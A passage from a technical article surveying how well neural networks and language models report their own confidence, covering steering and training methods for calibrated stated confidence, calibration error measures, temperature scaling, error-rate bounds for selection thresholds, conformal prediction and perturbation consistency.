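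Lee's task is the narrowest, with three texts that Lee picked because the youngest writer sounds the most formal. For five of the six models, stated confidence had either no correlation or a negative correlation with correctness. The failure can therefore occur in frontier models, but three texts are too few to tell how common it is.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered 99 trivia questions and stated their confidence along with each answer. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, with ECEs of only 0.048 and 0.029. These figures are imprecise because each model made just eight or nine errors.

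Meyer and colleagues then asked each model, in a separate request, for the probability that its answer was true. They had no access to token probabilities, so the models wrote this P(True) as a number. It ranked Sonnet's answers slightly better (0.959) than the confidence stated with the answer. DeepSeek's P(True) was too low, averaging 0.776 when 91% of its answers were right. Rewording the request without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a threshold set with one wording may not suit another.

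Checking the answer key by hand showed that the automatic marking had counted seven correct answers as wrong. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like a confident error, so a faulty key can make a model seem more overconfident than it is.

### What pushes the number up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for the parts that inflate stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. To measure each model's tendency to give high ratings, they subtracted the average logit of a set of low ratings (0 to 30) from that of a set of high ones (70 to 99).

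Zhao and colleagues then replaced the model's wrong answers with correct ones, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases, this sharply lowered the model's confidence even though the answer was now right. They used these cases to trace which components had kept confidence high for the model's own wrong answer.

A small group of components in the middle and late layers caused most of the model's tendency to give high confidence ratings, and largely the same components were involved on three different question sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of this tendency. Further substitutions showed that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

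Zhao and colleagues tried two ways to counteract the ten most important components while the model was writing its rating. Ablation replaces a component's output with a fixed average taken from the texts with corrected answers. Steering subtracts a fraction of the average difference between the original and corrected texts, which preserves more of the information about the individual question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering at half strength cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.063. Ablation lowered Llama's to 0.018. Steering also cut the ECE of the larger Qwen2.5-7B from 0.647 to 0.068. The gains were smaller on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where the best settings cut the ECE by about 33% for Qwen2.5-3B and 57% for Llama.

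The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, whereas ECE ignores ranking. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161 with ablation and 0.146 with half-strength steering, even though ablation gave the lower ECE. The answers were the same in both cases, so ablation probably erased some useful differences in confidence between them.

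Mazzaccara and colleagues found a related imbalance in Qwen3-4B. They identified features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that favour either certain or uncertain wording. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on answers expressed with certainty. They conclude that the model expresses certainty by default unless a few dedicated features override it.

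Tripling the activity of the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 falsely certain sentences and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". However, it corrected only 1 of 241 maximum scores. In those cases, the model had given the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, which was too high for the intervention to overcome. An intervention that corrects overconfident wording may therefore have almost no effect on numeric scores.

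### An internal signal the number does not follow

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a network contains a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it writes. They sampled 50 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded each network's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) just before it began to answer. They then used linear regression to predict the share of correct answers from these activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share.

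Another regression predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each regression defines a direction in the space of activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine of the angle between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost at right angles. Changing the activations along the confidence direction can therefore change the stated confidence while barely affecting the internal accuracy estimate. The two quantities could still be related across questions, because activations along both directions could rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets.

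Their repair has two steps. The regression first estimates the chance that the model will get the question right. A program then pushes the activations along the confidence direction while the model writes its confidence, just far enough for the stated number to match that estimate on average. These are the calibration errors on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
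|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Steering reduced the error by a factor of 3 to 11. Token probability was the worst of the three measures here, but Karmakar and Chatterjee found it better calibrated than stated confidence on MMLU-Pro. The type of question may explain the difference. On MATH, the model writes a worked solution before its final answer, and the solution usually determines that answer. A high token probability then mostly shows that the answer agrees with the solution, which may be wrong.

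The regression must be trained on labelled answers, so the repair depends on outside evidence. Anyone with access to the activations could also use the regression's output directly as the confidence score, so steering is useful mainly when the score has to appear in the model's own text.

Miao and Ungar tested calibration only on MATH, but they found that a confidence direction learned on MATH also changes stated confidence on three other question sets. Between the strongest downward and upward push, Llama's average confidence rose from about 5% to 76%, while Qwen's rose by only about 11 points. These results don't establish how strong a push is needed on a new task to make stated confidence match accuracy.

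### What post-training contributes

Part of the overconfidence may come from post-training, the stage in which developers take a model already trained to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give good answers. Lee cites 2026 work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while training for reward makes them overconfident. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not train a model to state less confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the reward comes from people who prefer assured answers, it favours higher stated confidence.

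Miao and Ungar's results allow a rough comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on four question sets was 45% to 52% when it had only been trained to predict text, and 88% after instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 60–67% to 88%, but Mistral-7B's hardly changed. Post-training can also raise accuracy, so part of these increases could be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing copies of one model saved at successive stages of training, which would better test the cause.

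### Training a model to report better

Post-training can also reward a model for stating the right confidence. One method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared gap that the Brier score averages. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

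p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when c equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.9 costs 0.33 on average and stating 0.6 costs 0.24.

During training, the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a value shrinks proportionally as the model writes that value less often. A model that almost always writes 0.95 therefore gets little chance to learn when 0.4 would be better. After they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

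They therefore added a preparatory stage, CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were correct, the correct responses got a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learned confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

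All the training used maths problems. The new tasks in this table are eight benchmarks of general question answering and reasoning.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Calibration reward (RLCR) | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
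| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The improvement only partly carries over to new tasks. RLCR cut the ECE by 58% on maths and by 34% on the new tasks. CalibSFT alone improved calibration on the new tasks but made the ranking worse. Combining the two still left an ECE of 0.182 on the new tasks, which is high for a model that got about 46% of the answers right. Wang and colleagues also tried four other calibration rewards, whose ECEs on the new tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without CalibSFT and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it.

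Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on example answers, which takes less compute than training with a reward. The target confidence for each trivia question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The original, preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. It failed because this filter removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model learned to write 95% every time. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

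When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan and needs replication. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of 5% or 95%. The answers at 5% were right 22% of the time and those at 95% were right 77% of the time, so both were still off by about 18 points. The training also reduced accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

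The models in these repair experiments all have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unclear whether the same methods would work as well on frontier models. The methods also require access to a model's weights or activations, which users of a closed model usually do not have.

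## Checking reported confidence on labelled cases and setting a threshold

Before acting on an MSP of 0.95 or a language model's "90%", users can count how often answers with such scores are right. This takes labelled cases and simple arithmetic, and it works for any confidence score from any network.

### Collecting the cases

The labelled cases should come from the conditions in which the system will run. The network must not have trained on them, because high confidence usually looks justified on training cases. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 until its training loss was 0.0068, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99% for the right class. On 1,000 images kept out of training, its average confidence (MSP) was 98.1%, but its accuracy was only 92.4%.

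Labelled cases can serve several purposes, and each purpose needs its own set. Gogulapati used 45,000 images to train the network, 2,000 to pick the best saved version, 2,000 to build the confidence scores and list candidate thresholds, 1,000 to choose among those thresholds, and 10,000 for the final test. A smaller project needs at least a calibration set, for adjusting the scores and choosing a threshold, and a test set that nobody uses until the end.

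The number of errors in these sets matters more than the number of cases. The network was wrong on 81 of Gogulapati's 1,000 calibration images, so only those 81 provide information about its errors. Wrong labels distort the error count. If a network is wrong on 2% of cases and another 1% have a wrong label, about a third of its apparent errors are labelling mistakes.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

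The next step is to group the answers by confidence and work out the accuracy of each group. Here are invented results for 1,000 labelled images of traffic signs:

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 50 | 0.52 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.86 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 750 | 0.98 | 705 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

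Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives

ECE = 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.058

The network is overconfident in every group, by about 6 percentage points on average. A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence, and a calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each group holds. Here, the gap of 0.16 would stand out most, although it covers only a tenth of the images. For uses where the worst case matters, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group. A group with only a few cases can easily distort this measure.

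Wide confidence groups can hide calibration errors. Most of the answers in the table fall in the top group, which is where a threshold would probably go. Suppose 500 of those 750 answers have an average confidence of 0.995 and are right 98% of the time, while the other 250 average 0.95 and are right only 86% of the time. The table shows a single gap of 0.04 for all 750, and splitting the group in two would not change the ECE.

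If the gaps between confidence and accuracy inside a group have opposite signs, they cancel and the ECE comes out too low. For example, suppose one set of answers has a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.95, and another set of the same size has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. If both sets are in one group, the average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90 and the ECE is zero. If each set has its own group, the ECE is 0.10. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, grouping can lower the calibration error but never raise it.

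With limited data, narrow groups have the opposite effect and make a calibrated network appear miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives confidences close to 0.90, and each group holds ten answers. Nine right answers would match the confidence, but chance often produces eight or ten, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.07. With 1,000 answers per group, it falls to about 0.008. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to increase the number of groups in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as many cases would justify twice as many groups.

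An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many groups and cases were used to calculate it. Comparisons are fair only when the grouping is the same, and even then small differences may be noise. Gogulapati measured ECEs of 0.026 and 0.019 for two scores on the same 10,000 images and drew no strong conclusion from the difference.

### Plotting errors against the share answered

A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors a threshold would remove, which ECE can't show because it doesn't measure how well confidence ranks the cases. To draw the curve, one sorts the cases from most to least confident and computes the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The curve plots these error rates, called selective risks, against coverage, the share of cases answered.

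In the invented example, the most confident 500 answers include 10 errors, so the selective risk is 2% at 50% coverage. It rises to 6% at 75% coverage and 14.1% when the system answers everything. Gogulapati's network, with MSP as the score, gave these results on the 10,000 test images:

| Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% |
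| 80% | 98 | 1.23% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% |

A perfect ranking would put all 708 errors last, so the system could answer 92.9% of the images without a mistake. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) make the same comparison for a CIFAR-100 network with a 29% error rate. A perfect ranking would have allowed 71% coverage with no errors, but the network got about 6% wrong at 50% coverage.

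Rescaling the confidence scores without changing the order of the cases leaves the curve unchanged, so the curve contains no information about calibration. Its low-coverage end, which matters most to a cautious designer, also rests on very few errors. For example, eight errors in 5,000 answers are compatible with a true error rate from 0.07% to 0.32%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which can hide where two scores differ. In Gogulapati's experiment, the accepted predictions at 50% coverage included 8 errors with MSP alone and 34 with a score that combined MSP with two other signals. At 90% coverage, the counts were nearly equal (283 and 286).

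The curve also doesn't show why a network falls short of a perfect ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) divide the shortfall into five parts: inherently ambiguous cases, a network too limited for the task, poor ordering, too few test cases, and a remainder from imperfect training and distribution shift. A better confidence score mainly helps with the ordering. If people can't agree on the label of a blurred sign, no score will make the network's answer reliable.

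### Temperature scaling

When the table shows overconfidence throughout, the standard repair is to divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.88. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it suits underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt on ImageNet. Dividing all the logits by the same temperature does not change the network's answers or its accuracy.

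To fit T, one minimizes the cross-entropy on the calibration set while keeping the network's weights fixed. Suppose the set has 100 cases, all with a margin of 4, and the network gets 88 of them right. The average loss is

- 0.50 at T = 1, where the confidence is 0.98 and each of the 12 errors costs about 4.0
- 0.37 at T = 2, where the confidence is 0.88
- 0.43 at T = 4, where the confidence is 0.73 and right answers cost more than they need to.

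The minimum is very close to 2, where the confidence matches the accuracy. In a real calibration set the margins differ, and T is a compromise among them.

A second round of minimizing the training loss helps because the calibration set, unlike the training set, contains cases the network gets wrong, and larger logits increase the loss on those cases. Fitting only one number also leaves little room to overfit.

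*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that a single best temperature exists as long as the network makes at least one error on the calibration set. Without any errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, where the "corrected" network would report 100% confidence in every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro think the most likely cause is a calibration set that is too small, and one of their remedies is to forbid temperatures below 1. They also show that the method works without the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the raised values gives the same result. This is useful when a supplier reveals only probabilities.

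Users of language models may know temperature as a setting that makes generated text more or less random. That setting uses the same formula, but people usually choose its value by hand, without labelled cases, so it doesn't calibrate the model's confidence.

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods. One of them, matrix scaling, replaces the single number with a full table of weights that mixes all the logits. These are some of their ECEs:

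| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 | did not converge |
| 20 News | Text network, 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Reuters (news articles) | Text network, 3 layers | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

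Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters when there are 100 classes. Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, and calibration was worse than with no correction. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error on the image datasets and half of it on 20 News, while Reuters had hardly any error to remove.

A single temperature cannot correct a network that is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others. It also corrects reported confidence only for cases like those in the calibration set. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network calibrated this way can still be confidently wrong after a distribution shift.

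### Why rescaling hardly helps to find errors

With two classes and a margin m, the confidence at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)). A larger margin gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so changing the temperature never changes the order of the cases. For every threshold on the old scores, there is a threshold on the new scores that accepts the same cases, including the same errors.

With three or more classes, two cases can trade places. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

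| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the first case, both rivals are moderately close to the top class. In the second, one is almost level with it and the other is far behind. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes further behind the top class, so both rivals gain in the first case, but only the distant one gains in the second.

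Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are extremely rare because they require finely tuned logits. That seems too strong, since two cases swap whenever their confidences cross at a temperature between 1 and the fitted value. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved the ECE of three networks but left their risk-coverage curves about as far from a perfect ranking as before. They also cite studies that found small improvements in ranking.

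Some corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each score with the measured accuracy of its group. It gave the CIFAR-10 ResNet in the table an ECE of 0.006, lower than temperature scaling did. In the traffic-sign example, however, it would assign 0.94 to all 750 answers in the top group, so no threshold could separate the 45 errors among them from the correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for systems that accept or reject answers.

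### Weighing the two costs

A threshold trades confident errors against needless fallbacks, meaning right answers that the system doesn't use. Let E be the cost of a confident error and F the cost of a needless fallback. For a case with probability u of being wrong, acting on the answer costs uE on average, and falling back costs (1 − u)F. Acting is cheaper when

u < F / (E + F)

If an error is 99 times as bad as a needless fallback, the system should act only when u is below 1%, or confidence is above 0.99. This calculation uses the confidence as a probability, so it works only for calibrated scores.

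One can also compare thresholds by counting errors and needless fallbacks on labelled cases, which doesn't require calibration. In the first example of this article, the threshold let through 20 errors in 1,000 cases and sent 120 right answers to the fallback. Suppose a stricter threshold lets through 5 errors and sends 300 right answers to the fallback. It avoids 15 errors but adds 180 needless fallbacks, so it is worth using if an error does more harm than 12 needless fallbacks.

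These costs are often hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of disengaging a car's autopilot, and prefer to start from a target error rate. The system then answers as many cases as it can while keeping its error rate on those cases (the selective risk) below the target.

### An upper limit on the error rate

A low error count on a few hundred cases can be luck. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the cases are independent draws from the conditions of use, each accepted answer has the same probability of being wrong, which is the true selective risk. The number of errors among n accepted answers then follows a binomial distribution.

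The exact upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would be just improbable enough to rule out:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here k is the number of errors observed, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low, 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no errors, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 300 cases,

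b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

Zero errors in 300 cases is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, because a network that is wrong 1% of the time would make no errors in 300 cases about one time in 20. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%.

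In this article's first example, the selective risk was 2.5% (20 errors in 800 certain answers), with an upper limit of 3.6% at 95% confidence. The remaining error rate was 2%, with an upper limit of 2.9% at the same confidence.

### Choosing and bounding on the same cases

The formula is valid only if the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. Trying many thresholds on the calibration set and keeping the best one violates this condition. Suppose 20 candidate thresholds all have a true selective risk slightly above the target, so each has up to a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be as high as 64%. They aren't independent, because the thresholds accept many of the same cases, but the chance can still be well above 5%.

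*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sets out two valid procedures. One is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and compute the limit on another. The other, the Bonferroni correction, uses a single set but divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, which someone must list before seeing the labels. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each one gets 0.0025:

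| Accepted cases | Errors | Limit for one fixed threshold | Limit after trying 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 800 | 20 | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.20% |

Researchers do not always correct their limits for the number of thresholds they try. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected limits and states that it offers no overall guarantee. It measures how well the chosen threshold works on separate test data.

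Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of thresholds they test. Their algorithm sorts the m labelled cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit on the selective risk is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. This takes about log₂ m steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases, so each step gets δ/13 instead of δ/5,000. Their theorem is that all the computed limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, they treat each threshold as fixed, although the choice of the next one depends on the labels already seen. Listing the thresholds in advance avoids this difficulty.

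They tested the algorithm on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.5%, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and 5,000 to test it. For a target error rate of 1% with δ = 0.001, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. But the upper limit they report for the error rate, 0.99%, is lower than their formula gives. Their figures imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images, for which the formula gives a limit of about 1.5% at δ = 0.001/13. The threshold met the 1% target on the test images, but the experiment doesn't support a guarantee of at most 1% error at 99.9% confidence.

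Gogulapati's audit is a more cautious example. It compared five confidence scores, each with 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, which makes 315 combinations. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 315 gives about 0.00016 for each. For a target of 5% with MSP as the score, the results were:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepted calibration images | 845 of 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 15 (1.8%) |
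| Upper limit for one fixed threshold | 2.7% |
| Upper limit corrected for 315 combinations | 4.0% |
| Accepted test images | 8,480 of 10,000 |
| Errors among them | 175 (2.1%) |

The correction reduces coverage. The network was wrong on only 2.1% of the test images it answered, so a looser threshold might also have met the 5% target, but 1,000 calibration images were too few to prove it. With smaller calibration sets, coverage at the same target fell to 80.4% (500 images) and 70.8% (250 images). After the correction, a 5% limit requires at least 171 accepted images even if the network makes no errors on them, and 171 is most of a set of 250. Gogulapati trained only one network and tested it only on clean CIFAR-10 images.

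*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same method to decide when a language model should decline to answer. In both settings, the limit holds for the accepted cases as a whole. It doesn't apply to a single image or to a subset, such as images taken at night, which would need its own limit.

### Split-conformal calibration

A system can return a set of classes that is likely to contain the right one, instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. Split-conformal calibration sizes these sets so that they contain the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

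A simple version works as follows:

1. For each of n calibration cases, compute 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct class. This score is high when the network gave the correct class little probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is no higher than that value.

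Suppose the 90th score is 0.85, so the set includes every class with a softmax probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives "limit 80" a probability of 0.70, "limit 30" 0.22 and "stop" 0.08, the system returns "limit 80 or limit 30", and the car could drive at 30 to be safe.

The method works for any network, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently under the same conditions are exchangeable. When the new case's score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

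This 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a lower rate. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calculates the minimum number of calibration cases needed for a usable threshold that guarantees the rate with 95% confidence: 29 for a rate of 90%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. The formula is the same as for an error-free test, (1 − b)ⁿ ≤ δ.

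Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* why an answer can be uncertain even when the set contains only one class. With two classes, a method can reach 90% coverage by returning the right class alone for 80% of cases, the wrong class alone for 10%, and both classes for 10%. It can also reach 90% by returning both classes for 90% of cases and the wrong class alone for the other 10%, so that every single-class answer is wrong. For deciding when to act on an answer, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend bounding the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers. *LEC* (2025) adapts the conformal approach to do this, again assuming exchangeability.

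The guarantee also holds only on average over all kinds of cases. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a skin clinic where the sets contain the right class for 92% of white patients, who make up 95% of the total, and for 62% of black patients, who make up 5%. The overall rate is still above 90%. In their own experiment on seven skin conditions, the sets contained the right class more often than required for ordinary moles but less often than required for melanoma.

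### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

Every method in this section assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. A change in how common each condition is can break a guarantee, even if the network performs as before in each condition. Suppose a network's certain answers are wrong 1% of the time in dry weather and 8% in rain. If 10% of the certain answers in the calibration set come from rain, the selective risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. In a wet autumn, when half of the certain answers come from rain, it rises to 4.5%, an increase that more calibration cases from the dry season would not have revealed.

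*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set a conformal threshold on clean ImageNet photographs and applied it to artificially corrupted ones, with corruption severity rated on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Corruption | Severity | Sets containing the right class | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84% | 6% |
| Brightness | 5 | 75% | 10% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60% | 17% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5% | 76% |

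An empty set means no class had enough probability to pass the threshold. A system can treat an empty set as a warning and switch to its fallback, which would have caught about three quarters of the images in the worst condition. But the other 24% got non-empty sets, and at most about a fifth of those sets contained the right class.

Mehrtens and colleagues found the same kind of failure with real images. They trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and the conformal guarantee held on further images from those clinics. It failed on images from two other clinics, and when they resampled the original images to change how common tumours were. After they recalibrated on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics, the guarantee held there too. If only the frequency of each class changes and the new frequencies are known, reweighting the old calibration cases is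 enough.

Recalibration requires someone to notice the change and label new cases. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) point out that exchangeability is hard to verify and that most remedies require knowing in advance what kind of shift to expect. Their method uses unlabelled cases from the new conditions to estimate how far the rate has fallen and partly correct for the drop.

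## Perturbing the input

Labelled cases can show how often answers with a given score are right, but telling a right answer from a wrong one with the same score takes further evidence about the individual case. The easiest place to look for that evidence is the input. If a network classifies a sign as "limit 80" but switches to "limit 30" when the image is tilted by two degrees, the first answer looks doubtful however high its MSP. Perturbation consistency measures how stable a prediction is under input changes that should not alter the right answer. Measuring it requires extra runs of the network but no labels, retraining or access to the weights. The extra runs are useful only if they reveal errors that the MSP misses, which they mostly don't on ordinary images.

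### The procedure

The measurement has three steps:

1. Choose several small changes, or operators, that preserve the right answer.
2. Apply each operator to the image and run the network on every altered copy.
3. Record how often the predicted class survives and how far the confidence moves.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, summarize these records in two numbers. Label stability (LS) is the share of operators under which the predicted class stays the same. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average size of the change in MSP. For K operators,

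LS = (number of copies with ŷₖ = ŷ) / K  and  CD = (1/K) Σₖ |c − cₖ|

where ŷ and c are the predicted class and MSP for the original image, and ŷₖ and cₖ are those for copy k. Their consistency score is the average of LS and 1 − CD.

Suppose the network classifies the original sign as "limit 80" with an MSP of 0.95. Five altered copies also give "limit 80", with MSPs of 0.93, 0.96, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95, but the sixth gives "limit 30" with 0.60. LS is 5/6, or 0.83, CD is 0.44/6, or 0.073, and the consistency score is 0.88. Oddly, CD compares the top probabilities even when they belong to different classes. If the sixth copy had given "limit 30" with an MSP of 0.95, CD would have been only 0.015, even though the network would have given the contradictory answer a higher probability. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions of CD, but the best one raised the AUROC of the consistency score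 by only 0.014.

The altered copies can also be used for test-time augmentation, which averages the network's softmax outputs over them. The average can serve as a new confidence score or produce a new answer. Averaging and measuring disagreement can give very different results. If the network assigns "limit 80" a probability of 0.55 on the original and all six copies, LS is 1 and CD is 0, so the consistency score is as high as possible, while the average is still 0.55.

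### Choosing changes that keep the right answer

Mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) tested how well the MSP from a single altered copy ranked a network's errors, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible order) to 100 (a perfect one). On CIFAR-100 photographs, the mirrored copy scored 85.3, almost the same as the original's 85.8. On house numbers, it scored only 38.6, compared with 68.1 for the original. They therefore used a small part of the labelled data to choose a separate set of alterations for each dataset.

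Kalita and Singh used the same six operators throughout. This table shows how often each one changed the predictions of convolutional networks with frozen ImageNet weights and a new final layer. STL-10 has photographs in ten classes, Intel-Scene has photographs of six kinds of scene, and OCTMNIST has small retinal scans in four classes.

| Operator | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
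| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Slight random noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
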